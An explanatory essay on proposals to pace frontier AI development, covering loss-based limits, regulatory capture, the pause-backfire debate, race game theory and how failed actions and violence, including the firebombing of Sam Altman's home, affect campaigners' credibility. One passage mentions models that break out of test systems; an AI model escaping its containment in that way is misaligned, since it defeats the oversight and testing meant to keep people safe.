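In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that loss alone would make a good limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan argued that labs could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning.

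Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, show how much that stage can add. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A limit on loss would have treated them the same. Comparing losses between labs is harder still, because labs divide text into different tokens and test their models on different data. Mowshowitz thinks it would be enough at first for each lab to show how its own models compare.

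These are ordinary difficulties in writing a technical standard, and the exchange went better than most earlier ones. Within two weeks, two fierce competitors had published figures they normally keep secret and were arguing about how to measure progress, though neither had named the limit at which it would stop.

### Would a slowdown favour the company that asks for it?

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics accused Amodei of this almost at once, and he had anticipated the charge. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks repeated it about the November plan.

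Karpf makes the case in most detail. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that each proposal happens to benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. He also argues that Anthropic could revise its own promises whenever they became inconvenient. He would rather see existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold the companies liable for the harm they cause.

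Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside a lab. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the lab employees nearby will eventually apply for a job at the lab. Karpf instead compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. This is a good argument for making such evaluators independent and giving them legal powers, which is roughly what Amodei asked for in November, but a weaker argument against having them.

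Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His critics can use this quotation against him, because a leader who can slow down and stay ahead gives up little.

Only some kinds of rules protect the leading lab. Suppose its best model scores 100 on a capability scale and improves by 10 points a year, while a rival's scores 90 and improves by 15.

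| Rule | Leader after a year | Rival after a year | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Nobody may improve by more than 5 points a year | 105 | 95 | 10 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A limit on how fast developers can advance protects the leader from a faster rival, whereas a limit on how far they can advance lets the rival catch up. Amodei's compulsory wait works like the first kind, and OpenAI's common limits work more like the second, although the first lab to prove that its safeguards were good enough could move past them first. Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion but a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Exempting smaller developers, as California does for the heaviest duties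 in SB 53, removes most of that problem.

The critics are right that some forms of pacing would entrench the companies that propose them. That is a reason to examine how the rules are designed and to have someone other than the labs write them. The danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a true warning. No government has adopted the rules, so they have not yet entrenched anyone. Anthropic's lead at the time of the essay came from its sales and its models.

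### Has any lab slowed down?

A few days after Amodei's first essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that no company had named a model it would delay as a result. By early December, OpenAI had shelved a version of Astra that failed its safety tests and Anthropic had postponed its latest model by six weeks, but no lab was known to have reduced its overall rate of progress.

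The available evidence suggests that progress was speeding up. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold that its safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that the company's models be improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI plausibly be the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already met the threshold. She works at METR, which had investigated the company's research, but she was giving her own view and had not seen the unredacted report.

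The best evidence for OpenAI is the record that Pachocki published. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

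The July letter and Amodei's September essay can't have caused the break, which came in February. The figures also can't show that these calls for restraint failed to slow OpenAI. A trend line through a handful of models since February is weak evidence of what changed after September, and a lab can improve faster than it did last year but still more slowly than it would have without public pressure.

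The figure of seven also makes the change look bigger than it was. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offered a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz's reading of the data fits this, because he found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years through reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, so the slow line before February understates how fast the company had been moving.

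Broader measures of capability do not show the same sudden break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which would explain the gap.

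## The argument that a pause would backfire even if it were adopted

The people who called for a slowdown in letters and essays assumed it would help. Some of their critics, including people who take the dangers of AI seriously, think it would make those dangers worse. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known version of this case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), and later writers have added to it. Their combined argument has four premises.

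1. Computer hardware keeps improving during a pause. When the pause ends, labs use all the extra computing power at once, and AI improves too abruptly for people to notice and correct mistakes.
2. Researchers and investment move to companies and countries that care less about safety.
3. Safety researchers can't study models more advanced than those that existed when the pause began.
4. A government that becomes convinced of AI's importance develops it for military use.

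Belrose judges a pause by its effect on the risk of catastrophe rather than its effect on the speed of AI development. A pause could delay powerful AI by two years and still make its arrival more dangerous.

She also thinks campaigners probably wouldn't get the pause they want. She expects any pause adopted in practice to leave out some countries, restrict software but not chips, and end hastily under political pressure. In a later note, she added that she would oppose even an effective worldwide pause, because the institutions needed to enforce it might lead to permanent global tyranny.

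### How much would an overhang matter?

An overhang is unused capacity, such as computing power, that builds up during a pause and could allow a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year, and governments ban all training for two years. The table shows how much computing power labs use, as a multiple of the starting amount.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
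|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Two-year pause | 1 | 0 | 9 | 27 |

The first models trained after the pause can use nine times as much computing power as the last ones before it. Labs would have reached that level by then without a pause, so the premise supports the claim that progress would be more sudden, but not that AI would end up more powerful.

A pause would make AI more powerful than it would otherwise have been only if the pause itself sped something up. Suppose that without a pause, labs' computing power would triple each year, giving them 9 times as much after two years. If a two-year pause somehow raised the yearly growth to a factor of 3.5, perhaps because governments outside the pause subsidised chip factories, labs would have 12.25 times as much. If it lowered the factor to 2, because companies saw less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training,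 labs would have only 4 times as much.

The second possibility seems more likely, because AI now drives much of the investment in hardware. In *What just happened?*, Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Belrose's estimate is based on 2006 to 2021, when the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum buys 16 times as much computing power after ten years but only 1.7 times as much after two. The tripling in the example is faster because it also includes increased spending by companies.

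A pause would slow the development of better training methods, since researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, and labs might end the pause less advanced than they would have been without it. But AI now writes much of the labs' code, so if a ban on training let labs keep using existing models for research, better methods could accumulate alongside better chips.

A sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than gradual progress, even if the final level is the same. With a pause, people spend the two years studying one generation of models and then face a much stronger one, instead of learning from the failures of a series of gradually improving models. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) comes from such jumps, because people may get only one chance to fix a dangerous system.

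There is some tension in her argument, however. She expects AI to improve gradually if there is no pause, partly because each increase in computing power brings a smaller benefit than the last. The same diminishing returns would make the jump after a pause smaller.

Governments could also raise the limit in stages. Belrose replies that progress would still be faster than normal while the limit was being raised. In the example, if labs took four years to return to the original trend, the computing power they used would have to grow 5.2-fold a year instead of threefold. But a government that could enforce a pause might also be able to prevent labs from catching up that quickly, or at all.

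AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found no clear examples. The closest case in a LessWrong discussion of the post was land speed records, where the effect was partial and did not last. This is only weak evidence about AI, since few technologies have had a crucial input improve quickly while a ban kept people from using it. According to the post, nobody knows whether AI would advance extremely fast after a pause.

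Ngo objects to how people have used the idea. AI researchers had discussed overhangs since at least 2008, but some later cited them as a reason to speed up. They reasoned that if labs exploited the easy improvements now, fewer would be left to cause a sudden jump later. Paul Christiano, for example, preferred a world in which training a transformative AI cost $10 billion to one in which it cost $1 billion, because companies already spending heavily would have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

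Ngo replies that people applied this argument to one input after another, including investment, better methods and public understanding of what AI could do. In each case, they assumed that something else would limit progress later. If safety-minded people help to speed up every input, nothing is left to limit progress. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", and points out that earlier work usually lets people do more later.

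This is a strong objection to speeding up AI to prevent an overhang. It is less effective against Belrose, who can oppose a pause without wanting labs to speed up.

### Would less careful developers take over?

Belrose predicts that a pause in some Western countries would push the least cautious researchers into illegal labs or jobs, possibly remote, with foreign companies. Governments outside the pause would spend more on AI to get ahead while they could. This would be substitution on a much larger scale than when Palantir took over part of one of Google's military contracts.

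In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that the pressure to build every valuable technology is weaker than people assume. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering and human genetic modification, which people have held back over safety or ethics. Very different countries restrict human cloning without having negotiated an agreement. Even a technology that nobody opposes can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939.

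AI may be harder to hold back than any of the technologies in Grace's examples. Belrose expects AGI to be the most useful invention ever and to give a greater military advantage than nuclear weapons. Companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI, which nobody ever did from human cloning. Grace's examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it would last under this much competition.

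How much a country risks by pausing depends on its lead. If it is two years ahead and its rival keeps up the same pace, it can pause for 18 months and still be six months ahead, but a 30-month pause would put it six months behind. The rival might also slow down if it has been copying the leader, because it would have less to copy during the pause.

A narrow lead may not be worth much anyway. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. It might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced state hackers. But theft also makes pausing riskier, since a rival that stole the leader's best model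 could continue development from there.

The premise also requires a rival determined to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They warn that an American dash for the lead could provoke a race, start a war, or leave nobody in control of the AI.

### What could safety researchers study during a pause?

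Belrose compares a pause with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy examples. In her view, they achieved very little and spread misleading ideas that no experiment could refute. She argues that a pause in 2023 would have limited them to working with GPT-4, which she considered fairly well aligned already.

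Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers also need time with each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before it is replaced. Much of their work is also testing whether models are dangerous, and these tests are far less useful if nobody can stop development when a model turns out to be dangerous.

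Both arguments can be right. A pause gives researchers more time with current models but delays their access to better ones, so its value depends on how much they can still learn from the current ones. Amodei made a similar point when he said that a pause made little sense in 2023 but a slowdown made sense by 2026. Models that break out of test systems give researchers much more to study than GPT-4 did, so this premise is weaker now than when Belrose wrote.

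### Would a worried government build AI itself?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that campaigners could convince the American government that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, and that the government would then "drive research and development for military purposes" rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful new technology for a century. The same researchers would carry on in military labs. In his view, this would repeat an earlier mistake, when warnings about powerful AI inspired entrepreneurs to build it.

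Unlike Belrose's premises, this one is mainly about what a campaign for a pause might produce instead of a pause. It has some support from 2024, when a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, named after the secret American project that built the atomic bomb. But the commission wanted to beat China, and its recommendation doesn't show that safety campaigners had any part in it. President Trump also talked about beating China when chief executives asked for a slowdown in September 2026, but he left their companies in private hands.

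That response is a weak test of the argument, because Trump thought the warnings were exaggerated. A government that believes AI is powerful but not especially dangerous has a good reason to race, but it would have a good reason to hesitate if it also believed it might lose control of AI. Landau-Taylor's argument depends on campaigners convincing governments of the power but not the danger, which is possible but not inevitable. The United States did build biological weapons for more than 25 years, but President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969.

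Landau-Taylor also doubts that a delay would be useful. He thinks American institutions are declining and that the government of 2035 would therefore handle AI worse than the government of 2025. This objection matters most to people who want time for government to improve. Many supporters of a pause mainly want time for technical research, which can progress even while institutions decline. He also sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he has less reason than they do to value a few extra years.

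### What models of a race can show

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do, can show which beliefs make racing sensible. In Grace's simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a weapon, at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes the other's possessions, worth 10. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own, and works through chances of 0%, 50% and 100%. If p is the chance of destruction, a player's average result is as follows.

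| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If p is below 45%, you do better by building, no matter what the other player does, which is an ordinary arms race. If p is above 90%, you should never build. In between, you should build if the other player builds and hold back if they hold back. Two players who trust each other can then both hold back, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

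These thresholds assume that destruction is no worse than losing your possessions to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, a loss of 100 instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only if p is below about 8%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should then hold back if the other player does, but build if the other player builds, because in that case the danger exists either way. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about racing because they differ over how bad it would be to lose.

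Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the risks of haste. A country whose rival is certain to race still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. However, they doubt that these payoffs capture everything that matters in that case.

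It matters more if your own choice affects your rival's. Suppose your rival will certainly race if you do, but might hold back if you do. Holding back is then better if the chance that your rival will do the same is above two-thirds with the original numbers, or above one-third with the revised ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact thresholds mean little, but a more dangerous race makes holding back worthwhile even when your rival is less likely to cooperate.

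In a more elaborate model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI that escapes control has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and your rival puts everything into speed. Your best choice is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because half the benefit of your safety work goes to your rival, and a safer rival is worth more to you than the chance to win unsafely. With other plausible numbers, going faster is better, and Grace's main conclusion is that the answer isn't obvious.

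Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers online, each playing a company, and analysed the choices of 338. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds.

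The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers publicly registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

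The result in the title came from later, exploratory analysis. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% in one version of the statistical model. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version that left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). It also varied with what a player had just done. The finding is not yet firm, but it justifies another experiment.

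The opponent's behaviour was a more reliable predictor. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. The researchers caution that this is only an association, because earlier rounds influence both players' choices.

Choosing Unsafe was not necessarily reckless, even in the riskiest group. A single Unsafe choice was enough to win a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, and it carried only a 10% risk of a setback. It would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a player who also chose Safe throughout. The game also rewarded one Unsafe choice much more than choosing Unsafe in every round.

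The experiment suggests how caution can break down between two competitors, but it can't show whether a pause would backfire, because the players had no way to propose one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster at one lab could harm everyone. The volunteers were individuals playing for a few minutes, while companies and states have laws, shareholders and years to negotiate. Grace's games include shared destruction, but they assume that each player knows the risk and what the other wants, and real governments disagree about both.

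### Who pauses matters

The four premises apply differently to a pause by one company, by one country and by international agreement.

| | One company | One country | Most leading countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Small, since rivals keep using new chips | Moderate, since progress continues abroad | Large, unless the agreement covers chips or ends in stages |
| Work moves to less careful developers | Likely | Likely, if rivals are close and can get chips | Limited to countries outside the agreement and secret projects |
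| Safety researchers lack advanced models | Mostly that company's own researchers | Partly, depending on access to foreign models | Nearly all of them |
| Military takeover | Unlikely | Possible | Possible in secret, in breach of the agreement |

No single pause faces all of these problems in their worst form. An agreement reduces the danger that careless rivals will take the lead but increases the danger of an overhang. Belrose's case is strongest against a long pause by one country with a small lead, because that country would lose ground to foreign rivals and might then abandon the pause in a hurry.

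Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of the 2023 debate in which Belrose took part, describes a "surgical" pause meant to avoid these problems. The leader keeps going until AI is about to become dangerous, then uses most of its lead to work on safety. A single lab could do this without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic follows similar reasoning in its current policy, promising to delay when it has a significant lead. But it is hard for a lab to know how far behind the others are and, as Anthropic found, whether a model has become dangerous.

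The argument mostly doesn't apply to very short pauses. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of six weeks. If computing power triples every year, it grows by about 14% in that time, which is too little to cause a dangerous jump, though six weeks is also too short for much safety research.

Belrose also objects that a worldwide pause could lead to tyranny. *Pause For Thought* considers that fear silly, because treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign or don't comply, and the public would turn against a ban that reached their own laptops. The objection is stronger against a ban lasting decades. As training became cheaper, governments would have to control more and more ordinary computers to enforce it, whereas a ban of a year or two could be enforced mainly at a few very large data centres.

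## How failed action costs credibility

Campaigners for a pause, employees who resign in protest, and directors who dismiss a chief executive all need other people to believe them. Their credibility is the weight others give to their next warning or action, based on their record. A failed attempt can damage that record even if it changes nothing at the lab, and the people who made it may not notice the damage until they next ask for something.

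### Standing that people earn and spend

In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), the psychologist Hollander compared a person's standing in a group to an account. Members earn credit by being good at what the group does and behaving as it expects, and they lose it by performing badly or breaking with expectations. How far someone can deviate before the group punishes them is their "idiosyncrasy credit", and once it reaches zero, the others stop treating them as a member. Hollander used this to explain why leaders seem both to follow a group's rules and to change them. They build up credit by conforming early, then use it to make changes later.

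In his theory, a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation, and each person's credit is separate in every group they belong to. Both points help to explain November 2023. Sutskever had a lot of credit with OpenAI's researchers, but Toner and McCauley did not work at the company and probably had little. Any respect they had earned among AI policy experts carried almost no weight at OpenAI.

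In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel studies a harder problem, in which the listener does not know what the speaker wants. He assumes that people can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. But someone with selfish motives also has a reason to tell the truth for years, and then to use their good reputation to mislead people when enough is at stake.

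A good record therefore can't remove all suspicion of an unusually big request. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump accused him of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" (McKay, 2026, *AI CEOs Predictably Suck Up to Trump Amid 'AI Pause' Debate*). A sacrifice can ease this kind of suspicion, because a selfish person would be less willing to make it. Coxon's sacrifice was one reason his warning was hard to dismiss.

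### How much a false alarm costs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how quickly trust can fall. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a warner is reliable, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In any given year, a reliable warner has a 10% chance of raising an unfounded alarm, and an unreliable one has a 50% chance. The listener then hears an alarm that looks unfounded. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those two chances:

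1.5 × (0.10 / 0.50) = 0.3

Odds of 0.3 to 1 are a probability of 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%. After a second such alarm, the probability falls below 6%.

Listeners often can't tell whether an alarm is unfounded, because nobody explains the grounds for it. Suppose a reliable warner has a 30% chance of raising a well-founded alarm each year, and an unreliable one has a 10% chance. Suppose also that well-founded alarms come with a convincing public explanation four times out of five, and unfounded ones never do.

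| What the listener learns | Chance if the warner is reliable | Chance if unreliable | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm was unfounded | 10% | 50% | 23% |
| The alarm was well founded, with an explanation | 24% | 8% | 82% |
| There was an alarm, with no explanation | 16% | 52% | 32% |

An unexplained alarm reduces trust almost as much as a clearly unfounded one, because people with good reasons usually give them. If they gave them only one time in five, perhaps because lawyers told them not to, trust would fall only to 47%. OpenAI's directors kept quiet partly to protect a source, but the staff did not know that and took the silence as a sign that the directors lacked good reasons.

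Someone who correctly warns of a 10% chance of an AI disaster will appear to have been wrong nine times out of ten. A fair listener would ask whether the evidence supported the 10% figure, but it's much easier to notice that the disaster did not happen.

### Who loses credibility

A failure can damage the credibility of the person who acted, the group they seem to belong to, or the concern they raised. After November 2023, the effects on the three were quite different.

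The directors themselves fared reasonably well outside OpenAI. In September 2024, less than a year after voting to remove Altman, Sutskever raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence, so some investors still trusted his judgement. Toner continued to work on AI policy, and sworn testimony from other witnesses later supported her account of Altman's conduct.

The reputation of effective altruism, the movement to which Toner and McCauley had ties, suffered more. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called Altman's return a "resounding victory" for "effective accelerationists", who want to build technology as fast as possible. The article presented this as bad news, but still complained that not even the board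 would say exactly why it had fired him.

The movement also had few friends among officials. Transformer quotes a former member of the Biden administration who said Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". The effective altruist label was still useful to opponents three years after the dismissal. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, presents the calls for a slowdown as a premeditated effort by the movement.

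These are opinions, several of them hostile, rather than surveys taken before and after the dismissal. They also don't show how much of the damage came from the board and how much from an earlier scandal. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, 15 days before the board dismissed Altman. About two days before the dismissal, OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed cutting the company's links with effective altruism. The movement's reputation was therefore already getting worse, and the board's failure probably damaged it further.

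Some of this blame was undeserved, since only two of the four directors who voted against Altman had known ties to the movement. But the board did not explain its motive, so other people supplied one and blamed the whole movement.

Concern about AI lost much less credibility. Staff at the labs kept raising it, as did people with no connection to effective altruism.

### Experiments on extreme protest

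Experiments on protest provide some of the best measurements of how drastic action affects support, though blocking a motorway is very different from voting in a boardroom. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, with 3,399 participants in total according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020). The researchers presented some participants with moderate protests and others with extreme ones, meaning protests that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump.

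In all six experiments, participants supported movements less when they used extreme tactics, and in five, they also supported the movement's central cause less. It made little difference whether participants had agreed with the cause beforehand. They tended to see the extreme protesters as immoral, which made them feel less connected to the movement and less willing to identify with it.

One result resembles a backfire. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme protests against Trump made people more willing to support him.

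Activists seem not to expect extreme action to lose them support. In a pilot survey of 121 activists described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take such action, and they generally believed it would win public support. The researchers suggest that protesters who take drastic action explain why, for instance with signs about the urgency of their cause.

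Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments gave both kinds of protest the same attention. Outside a laboratory, an extreme protest usually reaches far more people. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches a million and wins over only 1%. The march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000. This is a good objection as long as the blockade wins over more people than it repels. If it repels a net 1% of its audience, the extra attention increases the damage, and the movement loses 10,000 supporters.

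A drastic act can also help more moderate groups on the same side. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Each participant first read about one group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. In the radical version of the climate experiment, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

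| | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderates gained because they looked less radical by comparison. Radical tactics produced this effect, while radical aims made little or no difference. Support for the wider cause did not fall in either experiment. The moderates' gains were small, about 0.14 standard deviations for support in both experiments. The radical animal rights group lost roughly four times as much support through its tactics as the moderates gained.

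The design may also have exaggerated the benefit. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues expect that if opponents did persuade people of this, the moderates would gain less and might even lose. They also expect that moderates who publicly distance themselves from the radicals might gain more.

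Newer work on climate protest, reported by Anthropocene Magazine (2025), again found that extreme protesters reduced support for their own group. But in the second of two experiments, they left people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than moderate protesters did. Feinberg and his colleagues had mostly found the opposite effect on the cause. The most consistent finding is therefore that extreme protest damages the group that carries it out, while its effect on the cause is still disputed.

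### The attack on Altman's home

These findings became relevant to AI early on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Federal prosecutors also accused him of trying to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The district attorney said Moreno-Gama would face charges including attempted murder and arson. Authorities said he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses (Local News Matters, 2026).

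Moreno-Gama had posted in the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. His alias was "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* describes how his tone hardened until he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

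Some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, and online commentators called the attacker a PauseAI activist. These were attempts to link moderates to a radical, as Simpson and his colleagues had described. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the attack had raised questions about both organizations.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack "unequivocally" and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". It also gave checkable details about Moreno-Gama, who had joined the group's server about two years earlier and had no role in the group. He had posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. Including the flagged message made the statement more believable. The Future of Life Institute, which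 had organised the 2023 pause letter, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026).

The connection itself is weak evidence against PauseAI. Anyone could join its server, so a violent person who was afraid of AI might well have joined whether or not the group encouraged violence. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is about equally likely either way should barely change a listener's opinion of the group. The connection would be stronger evidence if moderators had welcomed or ignored threats.

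Nobody measured how the attack affected opinion of PauseAI or its cause. The experiments also concern organised groups, whereas Moreno-Gama is accused of acting alone. Three months later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter on pacing AI development, which suggests that the attack had not made the concern disreputable.

### The cost of keeping quiet

Some critics think the AI safety community has been much too careful with its credibility. Silence can also damage credibility. Suppose that in the earlier example a real danger arises in 40% of years. Reliable warners then warn of three-quarters of real dangers, and unreliable ones warn of a quarter. If a danger comes to light and the listener learns that the warner said nothing, trust falls from 60% to 33%, about as far as it falls after an unexplained alarm. Similarly, Hollander argues that when a group expects its leader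 to try something new, a leader who takes a "passive and ostensibly safe course" can lose status.

Speaking up can also build credibility, if the warning is accurate and comes with its reasons. In Sobel's theory, this is how people become credible in the first place. Someone who never says anything controversial may keep a clean record but gives listeners little reason to trust them on a controversial subject.

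Caution can become a habit, because there is always a more important occasion to save one's credibility for. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" kept safety researchers from establishing who among them was reasoning in bad faith. He includes himself. When he reread an old post that criticised the labs, he found that he had downvoted it at the time, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

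Ngo also describes how a silent insider's credibility can help the lab. Paul Christiano was widely respected for his thinking about AI safety, and Ngo could find no public criticism that he made of OpenAI while he worked there. Others therefore counted his good judgement in favour of the company's strategy, even though, as Ngo understands it, Christiano had opposed part of it internally.

Transformer argues that by working mostly behind closed doors, the AI safety community left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and "radicalized individuals". On this view, a public movement gives frightened people an alternative to attacking someone's house. Transformer also points out that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence against oil executives that one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

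The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He told Transformer that he was wary of communicating about extinction to people who lack the background to judge it. He regards experts' credibility as one of the community's strongest assets, and thinks a badly run popular movement could ruin it. The Center for AI Safety faced this danger when clips surfaced in which its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The center parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the language.

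Leicht's worry is a good reason to be careful about evidence and wording, and Sherman's remark would have been a mistake at any level of public concern. But the worry is a weaker reason to say nothing, because most of the damage in the cases above came from violence, threats or a lack of explanation, and a frank public warning requires none of these.

A warner can also regain lost credibility. In the example, trust in the warner falls to 23% after one false alarm. One well-founded, explained warning raises it to 47%, and a second raises it to 73%. If the original alarm turns out to have been right, trust rises straight to 82%, because the listener no longer counts it as a false alarm.

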